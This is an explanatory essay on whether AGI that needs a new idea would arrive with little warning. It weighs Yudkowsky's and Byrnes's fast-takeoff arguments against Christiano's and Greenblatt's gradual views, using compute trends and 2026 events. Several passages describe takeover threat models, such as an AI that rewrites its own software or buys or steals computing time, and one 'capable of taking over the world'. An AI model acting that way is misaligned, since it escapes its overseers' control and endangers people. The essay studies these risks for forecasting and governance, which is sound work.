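# Would general AI that depends on a new idea arrive with little warning?

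## What it means for AI to wait on an idea

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. Researchers disagree about what today's systems need to reach either. Some expect existing methods to reach AGI once companies use enough computing power. Others believe that an essential idea is missing and that more computing power cannot replace it. The answer affects how much notice the rest of the world would get. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, and suppliers and power companies can see the work under way, but someone can have an idea in an afternoon.

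### How training works and what people count

Today's leading AI systems grew out of the large language model (LLM), which first learns to predict text and is then refined further. An LLM is built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the program writes fluently and can answer questions on most subjects.

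Developers then run further stages, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever worked. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to match and overtake text prediction in the computing they use, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). When training ends, the model's numbers stop changing, so a released model does not learn lastingly from what its users tell it. This is one of the gaps that researchers name most often.

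Training an AI model consists of additions and multiplications. Each one is a FLOP, and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. The largest runs use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Better methods reach the same result with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. They measure it by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is ten. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by the gain gives its effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published a best guess that the computing needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The data are thin, and published estimates for the text-prediction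 stage alone range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The term "algorithmic" is also loose, since much of the gain probably comes from better training data. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, treats better data and more efficient algorithms as separate sources of improvement.

Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind LLMs, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A small trial of such an improvement therefore shows only part of its benefit.

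### Two kinds of bottleneck

Modern weather forecasting waited on computing. Lewis Fry Richardson published the basic method in 1922, after trying it by hand. The method, which steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time, became practical only with the electronic computers of the 1950s.

The wheeled suitcase needed a new idea more than new materials. Wheels and suitcases had both existed for generations before manufacturers combined them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), along with the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and the original Bitcoin. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies with extreme profit potential, which weakens the comparison considerably because few technologies promise more profit than AGI.

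More precisely, let *f*(*C*) be the capability that the best known methods reach with training compute *C*, and let *A* be the level that counts as AGI. AGI is compute-gated if *f*(*C*) reaches *A* at some affordable *C*. It is insight-gated if *f*(*C*) stays below *A* at every affordable *C* but an undiscovered method would reach it. In the insight-gated case, the compute-equivalent gain of the missing method is, for practical purposes, infinite, because no affordable amount of compute would let the known methods match it.

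This definition doesn't specify how much hardware the missing method would need. It might need the largest data centre on Earth, or far less hardware than the world already owns. The second case would be a hardware overhang, in which existing chips exceed what the new algorithm needs. People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly tend to believe both that an idea is missing and that it will take little compute to run, but evidence for one of these beliefs is not evidence for the other.

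The missing idea could also be modest or radical. A paradigm is a basic way of building and training AI, and Genewein and colleagues separate evolutions of the present paradigm from shifts to a new one. They count learning after release and longer memory as evolutions, because large research communities already work on them with the biggest models. A shift would replace the learning method itself. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they think some evolutions will be necessary. They call predicting true shifts "near impossible". If they are right about the consensus, most of the field accepts that something is missing but disagrees about whether it is an addition that many teams are already building or a replacement that one team could find alone.

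### Four dates, and how notice disappears between them

Warning time is the interval between the first evidence that would justify action and the arrival of the dangerous system. How much of that interval anyone could use depends on four dates:

1. *t*₁: someone finds the idea.
2. *t*₂: outsiders could detect it, because a paper, a product, a leak or an odd pattern of spending gives them something to see.
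3. *t*₃: the people with the power to act accept what the evidence means.
4. *t*₄: a system that uses the idea becomes dangerous, whether through misuse or through a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend.

Warning time runs from *t*₂ to *t*₄. Usable notice runs only from *t*₃ to *t*₄:

*t*₄ − *t*₃ = (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₂ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂)

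Usable notice is the time between discovery and danger, minus the time the idea stays hidden and the time people spend arguing about it. Suppose danger comes six years after discovery. If the people who find the idea keep it quiet for two years, and regulators then take three to decide whether the early results are significant, one year remains. A law that takes two years to pass would come into force a year too late. If a company runs a dangerous system internally before outsiders could detect anything, *t*₄ comes before *t*₂ and there is no warning at all.

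The Transformer shows how long these lags can be. Google researchers published the design in 2017, so outsiders could read about it at once, but to them it looked like a better translation program. ChatGPT, the first great commercial success to use it, came five years later, and the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety met in November 2023. The idea therefore took about six years to reach the agenda of heads of government. The next one may take less time to have large effects. Most of the five years before ChatGPT went into scaling up, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and the big data centres now exist. That would shorten the gap between *t*₁ and *t*₄ without speeding up the debate in between.

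A signpost could speed it up. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that people agree in advance would be a sign that AGI is near. Agreeing on one lets people have part of the argument before the evidence arrives.

### Why forecasts and rules count FLOP

If only a lack of compute is holding back AGI, the date of the method's discovery hardly matters, because everyone already has the method. The useful signal is then the growth of training runs, which forecasters and regulators have learned to watch.

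They had good reasons to use training compute. It is a single number that a company can calculate from its chips and hours, and outsiders can often estimate it when the company doesn't publish it. It is expensive, so only a few organisations can buy it in bulk, and their purchases leave traces. Above all, it has tracked capability. Genewein and colleagues describe performance that follows approximate power laws, in which prediction error falls by a roughly fixed proportion each time developers multiply compute, data and model size by a fixed factor. Benchmark scores are the obvious alternative, but Epoch AI points out that models reach the top of most tests too soon for the scores to show a long trend. Lawmakers have adopted training compute too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP.

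All of this evidence, however, comes from inside one paradigm. Genewein and colleagues examine four routes from AGI to superintelligence and find that only scaling has past data that can be used to fit a forecast. That explains why published forecasts are so often about scaling, but it doesn't make the other routes less likely. Their discussion of search also gives a reason for caution, because adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, and the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

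Even within the paradigm, capabilities now track training compute less closely. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Price and colleagues describe three futures for AI development, depending on whether data run short and whether algorithms can use more data. Small systems dominate in two of the three, and there a FLOP count would be a poor guide to capabilities.

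### Where AI stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day the organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and behind its mathematical library certified the result, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

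IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) places the proof among ten days of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, some of them still only proposals, and observes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

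In this case, people recognized the result in one day because software could check all 17 million lines of the proof. No comparable tool can confirm that a new learning algorithm leads to AGI.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that the remaining gaps between AI and superhuman performance in every field "are no longer intelligence" but domain know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is nearly as confident about dates but less confident about how much has already been solved. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved.

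Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks LLMs are a dead end. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves, at his start-up AMI. At the end of November he was still making the case, using a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion word fragments of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve, at two megabytes a second, has carried about as much data in that time. LeCun infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

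The sum is correct, but the inference is weaker than it looks. Raw bytes are a poor measure of learnable content, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the last, and children born blind grow up fully intelligent. The laboratories have also moved beyond text prediction, as the later training stages show. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that learning to act in the physical world needs something LLMs lack. The Riemann proof is little evidence against that claim, since mathematics offers endless practice in which every attempt can be checked exactly. The proof is strong evidence against the cruder view that LLMs can only rearrange what people have already written.

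Wang and LeCun may in part be describing the same gap. A system that learned as well as a person would pick up a trade's know-how on the job, as a newcomer does. The question is whether developers can supply that know-how field by field or need a different way of learning. Researchers have not agreed whether extending existing architectures will be enough, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Genewein. Wang and LeCun each have a company whose prospects depend on the answer.

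### Four expectations about notice

People who take seriously the possibility that general AI needs a new idea disagree about takeoff, the transition from AI that matters little to AI far more capable than people. Byrnes's view is close to an older scenario, which he describes in *Foom & Doom 1*, in which a small team builds the AI and takeoff is very fast. One reader who replied to him hoped that new systems would "learn badly before they learn well", and another argued that LLMs would have to outdo human researchers before they could find a better paradigm. Astral Codex Ten offers another view, in which the companies with the most computing power adopt the new idea and carry on.

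| Position | How the idea arrives | Warning it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, on little hardware | A small group finds it; Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough, even for training | Little or none: days to months from unimpressive to superintelligent in the older scenario |
| Weak at first, improving in public | Early versions perform badly and improve where others can see them | The longest: a period of visible, clumsy systems |
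| Largest computer owners first | Leading companies try out existing proposals once LLM scaling stalls | Roughly what scaling forecasts already give, after "a few months of confusion" |
| AI systems find it | LLMs first surpass human researchers, then discover the better method | Visible growth in AI's research ability beforehand, and possibly little time afterwards |

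## The case that the idea would come suddenly and need little hardware

People who expect almost no warning make two separate claims. The first is that observers will keep disagreeing about what the evidence means even when it is good, so the interval between *t*₂ and *t*₃ will take up most of the available time. The second is that very little work separates a program that looks irrelevant from one that is superintelligent, so the evidence that could settle the disagreement will appear only just before the danger does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued for both. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument and is more specific about time and effort.

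### Smoke without an alarm

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no fire alarm. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reacted 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people hide their worry while they check how others are reacting, so they all look calm to each other.

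A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky expects progress in AI to produce many warning signs, all open to dispute, but nothing that would make it socially safe for everyone to act at once.

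Part of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that outsiders will do worse, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most people judge by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge a problem by their current tools. Yudkowsky asked how long it takes for something the whole field of neural networks can barely do to become a week's work for one graduate student. The most common answer was five years.

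The cases of the two inventors show that insiders can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. Yudkowsky picked cases in which experts were too pessimistic, and AI researchers have a long record of being too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Fermi's estimate was also not a gross mistake, because his 90% left a 10% chance for what actually happened.

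Yudkowsky describes a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, systems scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out something for two years.

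He found similarly unstable answers in a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked when every *occupation* could be automated gave a 50% chance within 121 years, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The second group had first dated several easier jobs one by one, which may have made their last answer later. Even so, a forecast that shifts by 77 years with the order and wording of the questions is a poor reason to wait.

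Parts of Yudkowsky's essay are out of date. In 2017 a researcher risked ridicule by saying that AGI was near, but Hassabis, who was at the 2017 conference, now publicly gives 2028 or 2029 as a date for it. Yudkowsky had allowed that talk of AGI in ten or fifteen years might become respectable shortly before the end, and he expected other experts to keep disagreeing, as Wang and LeCun do. The new openness also mostly concerns LLMs. If the missing idea lies elsewhere, the people who find it will have to persuade an audience that has spent years watching a different technology. Yudkowsky also gave substantial weight to the possibility that there would be no public sign at all, and that most people would learn of AGI from the headlines, as they learned of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

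### Returns on reinvested intelligence

An older argument concerns speed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Yudkowsky asks how much each round of improvement would add to the next, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

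He illustrates it with Fermi's nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The important quantity is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A burst of neutrons dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. In December 1942 Fermi withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, and he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

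The growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. For the immediate neutrons alone, *k* was 0.9946. If it had been 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half. Fermi was safe because he understood the atoms and had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would take *k* past one. Someone who only extrapolated the earlier readings would have had no warning. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from analogy, but the example shows why a smooth past trend is weak reassurance when nobody understands the process that produced it.

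He then describes three cases for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* well below one).** Suppose an AI that spends *w* units of work on improving itself gains only log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000, the first round yields about 6.908. Reinvesting that gain gives log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above one).** The world economy already behaves like this, since people reinvest their discoveries and growth stays roughly exponential. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and people have some time to react.
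- **Explosion (*k* well above one, with quick returns).** The first system to cross the line rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion on two grounds. First, evolution did not need exponentially more selection to keep improving the minds of human ancestors, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Second, people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent. He admits that his short version of the evolutionary argument is heavily oversimplified, and he treats the size of the returns on such reinvestment as an open problem. The evolutionary evidence is also indirect, because it concerns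 natural selection acting on brains and gives little indication of how hard it would be for a program to improve its own code.

### The brain as proof that something is missing

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky emphasized the wrong stage of AI development. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough to transform AI research, the critical period is over, because the same competence would carry over to every other field. He thinks the important question is how an AI gets that competence.

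*Foom & Doom 1* openly leaves two of its premises undefended. One is that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, no matter what developers add in data, further training or surrounding software. The other is the estimate that a single gaming graphics card might be enough hardware. It argues for the remaining steps, though some of them depend on these two premises.

The argument starts with the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he reasons, someone could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and does science as a person does. Existing simulations fall far short of this. An important learning algorithm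 is therefore still undiscovered, and people already know that it works because the brain uses it.

Some neuroscientists would dispute the uniformity, so he offers a fallback argument. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and also has to describe the rest of the body. Little of the human genome has changed since our common ancestors with chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rocket ships with the same brain design, though none of these helped anyone on the savannah.

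This is good evidence that a general learner can have a compact description. It is much weaker evidence that LLMs need the same algorithm, since two different designs can reach the same ability. A short description may also take a very long time to find. Nervous systems evolved for hundreds of millions of years before they had this algorithm, and Byrnes accepts that researchers have not found it after decades of work and billions of dollars.

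Byrnes argues that a simple idea can go undiscovered even when a lot of money is at stake. Besides the suitcase and the other overlooked inventions, he points to the Riemann Hypothesis, which has carried a million-dollar prize for years and remains unsolved, though its proof might turn out to be short and elegant. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

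The Riemann example is much less convincing now that the proof has come with the help of a heavily funded LLM. The proof is very long, but formal proofs are far longer than the ideas behind them, so its length doesn't rule out an elegant central idea. So far, though, it looks more like a hard problem solved with large resources than one solved by a simple insight that everyone had missed.

### What LLMs would lack

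Byrnes calls the missing piece a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He has in mind the ability to work out an unfamiliar job without being prepared for it. He thinks LLM developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and human labour.

Byrnes explains this by comparing three views of how AI would enter a new field, such as designing industrial equipment. Many economists expect people to spend years adapting AI to the work. Many who expect LLMs to become AGI think that other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks that no adapting will be needed. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design or, with a few hours' practice, learn to steer an unfamiliar robot. He argues that an AI with the same core would learn new work the same way. By his test, an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow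 it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

If he is right, much of the usual warning disappears. Forecasters who expect AI to spread field by field can watch each field for the specialised data, products and staff that adaptation requires, but a system that needs no adaptation would not produce these signs.

### Why early versions would look useless

The next step is the most original, and the most important to the argument that there would be little warning. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human writing. This makes them useful quickly, because the text already contains the results of human thinking, but it also naturally limits them to roughly what people know. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn differently and not be useful as early.

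His examples come from human learning. A person who hears a baffling sentence usually says "huh?" and doesn't repeat it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, but an LLM trained on data without grammatical language would never start producing any. He concludes that brains don't learn mainly by copying.

Byrnes therefore compares the future system to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself without studying human games. Such a program starts with random moves, and most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human. Going far beyond that level takes little more. In his later comments, he notes that the program surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of these games in a 72-hour training run.

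Byrnes also argues that LLMs can already do a great deal cheaply, so a new kind of AI will get little money or attention until it does something they can't. Doing that requires language and real intellectual work. He can think of no obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also keep a brain-like system from reaching this earlier point, so almost all the difficult work would happen while hardly anyone cares. The research would probably be treated like probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that model uncertainty, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but is ignored by most people in AI.

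In an interview in early 2026 he made the same point with an analogy to aircraft and rockets. Someone who invents a heat-resistant tile for a rocket has made real progress towards spaceflight, but the tile doesn't improve aeroplanes and has almost no commercial value by itself. He said researchers publish components of new learning methods all the time, and others dismiss them because they don't improve LLMs.

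AlphaZero is a convenient but unusual comparison because the rules of Go are complete, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the final score settles who won. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on Byrnes's 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which AlphaZero used). The reader wrote that Go has features most fields lack, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI would take off elsewhere. Byrnes replied that he had meant only to contrast AlphaZero with LLMs. The example therefore gives little support to the 2025 takeoff argument. It also leaves open whether developers could give a brain-like system a head start by training it on human text, even though brains manage without one.

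### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI first does something impressive, such as helping with AI research or opening a large new market, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and development. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. In AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years, according to Byrnes.

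He allows between zero and two calendar years for AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. At the low end, AI would pass both points in a single training run, perhaps within the same week.

He gives several reasons the stretch would be so short. Once a design matches a human, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in status, and copy it. The copies could directly exchange what they learn. Researchers who understood the outline could also consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers on how the brain works whenever they got stuck on the remaining details.

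Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, replies that an AI's speed and ability to be copied might come first and make up for its other weaknesses, so the gains would be spread over years instead of arriving together at the human level. Byrnes answers that progress can be slow only if at least one ingredient is slow to add. Something would have to keep the system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while still allowing impressive results, and he can't think what that would be.

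This is a fair question for the gradualists, but it establishes little by itself, since engineers often meet obstacles that nobody had foreseen. He concedes in a footnote that the obstacle could be ten thousand small problems rather than one large one, but he rejects this because he believes in the simple core. The estimate of 30 person-years is therefore only as reliable as the claim about the core. In July 2026 he added a note on the common view that LLMs improved through many small algorithmic gains. To the extent that this happened, he wrote, it reflects their dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

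Byrnes also responds to the objection that human children take two decades to grow up. He expects a training run from random settings to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks, assuming that software could learn more than a hundred times as fast as a child. A hundredfold speedup would cut twenty years to about ten weeks, so two weeks would require roughly a five-hundredfold speedup. Either length fits easily within two years, though at ten weeks each, only about ten runs could be done one after another in that time.

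### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Many people who expect a fast takeoff rely on AI systems to speed up AI research. Byrnes doesn't need that, and he uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to explain why:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Those who expect LLMs to take off quickly think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will make optimisation power rise faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so the same number of people working at the same pace would be enough for a fast takeoff. If the AI also improves itself, the last part of that short period will be even shorter.

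A takeoff driven by self-improvement should at least come with a warning sign, since AI systems would be doing more and more of the research beforehand. Byrnes's version wouldn't produce that sign.

He also expects no public release before superintelligence, and possibly not much use inside the organisation that builds it. Until the last year or two before then, there would be nothing worth selling. The developers would have no pressing need for revenue because the hardware is cheap, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than preparing a product. Some developers might hold back for safety or ethical reasons, and others would want to study the system before offering it to anyone. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, except that chips would be better and everyone would take LLMs for granted.

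AI companies have so far behaved differently, releasing systems early to win customers and staff. Byrnes would reply that they had months or years in which a release made sense, and that a team with almost no gap to cross wouldn't have that time. A team could still choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would work only if one group had a large lead, kept its algorithm secret and used the lead for testing, and that it would gain months at best.

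But the scenario doesn't require secrecy. Byrnes believes the work that matters is being done now by researchers who try out small models and post the results openly, so *t*₂ could come years before the danger. Outsiders could read the papers but would have no reason to pick them out from thousands of others, and by the time the results looked important there would be little time left to argue. This would be an extreme case of Yudkowsky's point about smoke.

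The new paradigm could arrive suddenly without arriving soon. Byrnes guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says that nobody knows. Judging by recent progress, he doubts that anyone will find it in less than five years, though he doesn't rule it out. Developers went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, while also building huge data centres and training a large workforce, which he thinks the next paradigm won't require.

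### How 2026 strained the premise about LLMs

All of this assumes that LLMs won't reach general AI first. In June 2025 Byrnes wrote that the world would find out "quite soon" whether they would. He adjusted what he had said in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates.

Byrnes used to predict that LLMs would plateau. He now thinks that was the wrong word, because it suggests that they would stop improving altogether, and even chess engines still get better at chess. He means that LLMs will never match a human brain on certain dimensions. When Liron pressed him on coding agents, which can work for hours on their own, he said he had never had a firm forecast, but that if he had been forced to guess, what LLMs can now do would have surprised him. He hadn't tried the newest agents himself.

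He now says that LLMs are limited in open-ended learning. If millions of them were sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data, he doubts that they would build new knowledge on top of new knowledge, as people did between 3000 BC and today. An LLM can hold a new concept in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but most of its knowledge is stored in numbers that training fixed. He thinks a system has to keep changing those numbers to develop a field over months. He still expects the new paradigm to go from obscure to superintelligent in a year or two, or less.

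The restated limit is harder to test than the old one. In the summer of 2026 he repeated, in reply to readers, that LLMs lack a certain ability to figure things out, "not now and not ever". He said he was stating this without defending it, and admitted he found it hard to turn into predictions about future LLMs. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but his premise doesn't rule out a wide range of other abilities that would be alarming.

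People disagree about where LLMs get their abilities. Byrnes says they come mostly from imitation, because predicting text gives the model information with every word fragment, while reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, may give it a single verdict after a long attempt. He cited a paper in which a model's first answer after reinforcement learning could usually be found among a thousand attempts it made before that training, which suggests that the training had mostly made good answers more likely. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, draw the opposite lesson, that major gains now come from using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

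The two accounts are closer than they look. Byrnes grants that a small change to the model can make it much better at what companies care about. One reader of his post objected that the amount of information is a bad measure of importance, because a general method of reasoning might contain very little information. The objection is sound, and Byrnes's own belief that the core of intelligence is simple supports it, since a small amount of well-chosen training might add a simple core.

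The mathematics of 2026 challenges Byrnes's claim more strongly. Byrnes discussed an earlier LLM result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He said mathematicians learned from it much as one learns a stranger's name, because those with the right background could quickly fit it into ideas they already had. The later Riemann proof fits that description less well, since no human yet fully understands it. Byrnes's comparison fails if mathematicians need years to absorb new ideas in the proof, but holds if they find a vast assembly of familiar techniques. A person also chose the approach to the proof, whereas Byrnes's claim concerns what LLMs could build over long periods without a person guiding them.

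Work on continual learning bears on the claim more directly. A reader of another of Byrnes's posts, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, pointed to methods that Sakana AI published in February 2026 for updating an LLM almost instantly from a document. These methods show that developers can put existing knowledge into a model quickly, but that is a lesser feat than the one Byrnes says is impossible. Another reader suggested that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and that developers could train the next model on the results. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long, because the model would sometimes be wrong, training would lock the errors in, and later models would build on them. Checking the results against experiments or formal proofs would catch many of these errors, at least in fields that allow it.

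He did offer one testable prediction. He guessed, though he wasn't certain, that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. If an LLM mastered such a language by practising and then used it to build things its inventor hadn't thought of, that would be strong evidence against his premise.

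## The case that a new idea would start weak and improve in public

Someone who believes that AGI needs a new idea can still expect warning before AGI arrives. On this view, the first working version would perform poorly, its makers would demonstrate or sell it anyway, and later versions would improve in public. This would give months or years of warning, even if the idea itself came suddenly.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, made a similar case in a detailed reply to Byrnes. He says his expectation of a slower takeoff doesn't depend much on LLMs reaching superintelligence. Most of his argument would apply to whatever replaced them.

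### A worse version comes first

The economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Christiano took up its defense in a 2018 essay, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes about twenty years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice.

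Christiano argues that someone will build a crude version of a machine before a good one, because the crude version is easier to build. A slightly worse AGI would also be worth building, because it would affect the world almost as much as the full one. He reasoned that if a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought an AI that could transform the economy, and its owners would have enjoyed six months of enormous profits. Investors seeking those profits would fund the weaker system, so the public would see it first. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

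Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. A human's brain is only about three times larger than a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees build almost nothing. If the AI just short of AGI resembled a chimpanzee, nobody would pay for it and there would be little warning. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas engineers will try to make each AI useful. He argued that they will accept a slow or expensive system to get generality early, so the first general systems should be weak.

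Yudkowsky found that last step plausible, but objected that human evolution shows that a small change in design can make a great many abilities possible at once. Christiano's reply gives a reason why AI development might go differently from evolution, but it can't rule out that such a change remains to be found.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He agreed that precursors would exist but doubted they would have much effect, because a system might contain 95% of the final technology and have far less than 10% of its impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

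He also cited the Wright brothers as an example, since they did not first build an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. This helps him less than it seems to, because they did have a partial version, an unpowered glider that they flew hundreds of times in 1902, a year before their powered machine flew. But hardly anyone noticed the glider, which supports his larger point.

Regulation was another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at its usual few per cent a year until the end, because law and bureaucracy hold back most industries more than a lack of cleverness does. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a stronger version of the same AI became dangerous. Economic growth would then give almost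 no warning, though demonstrations of the technology might give a good deal.

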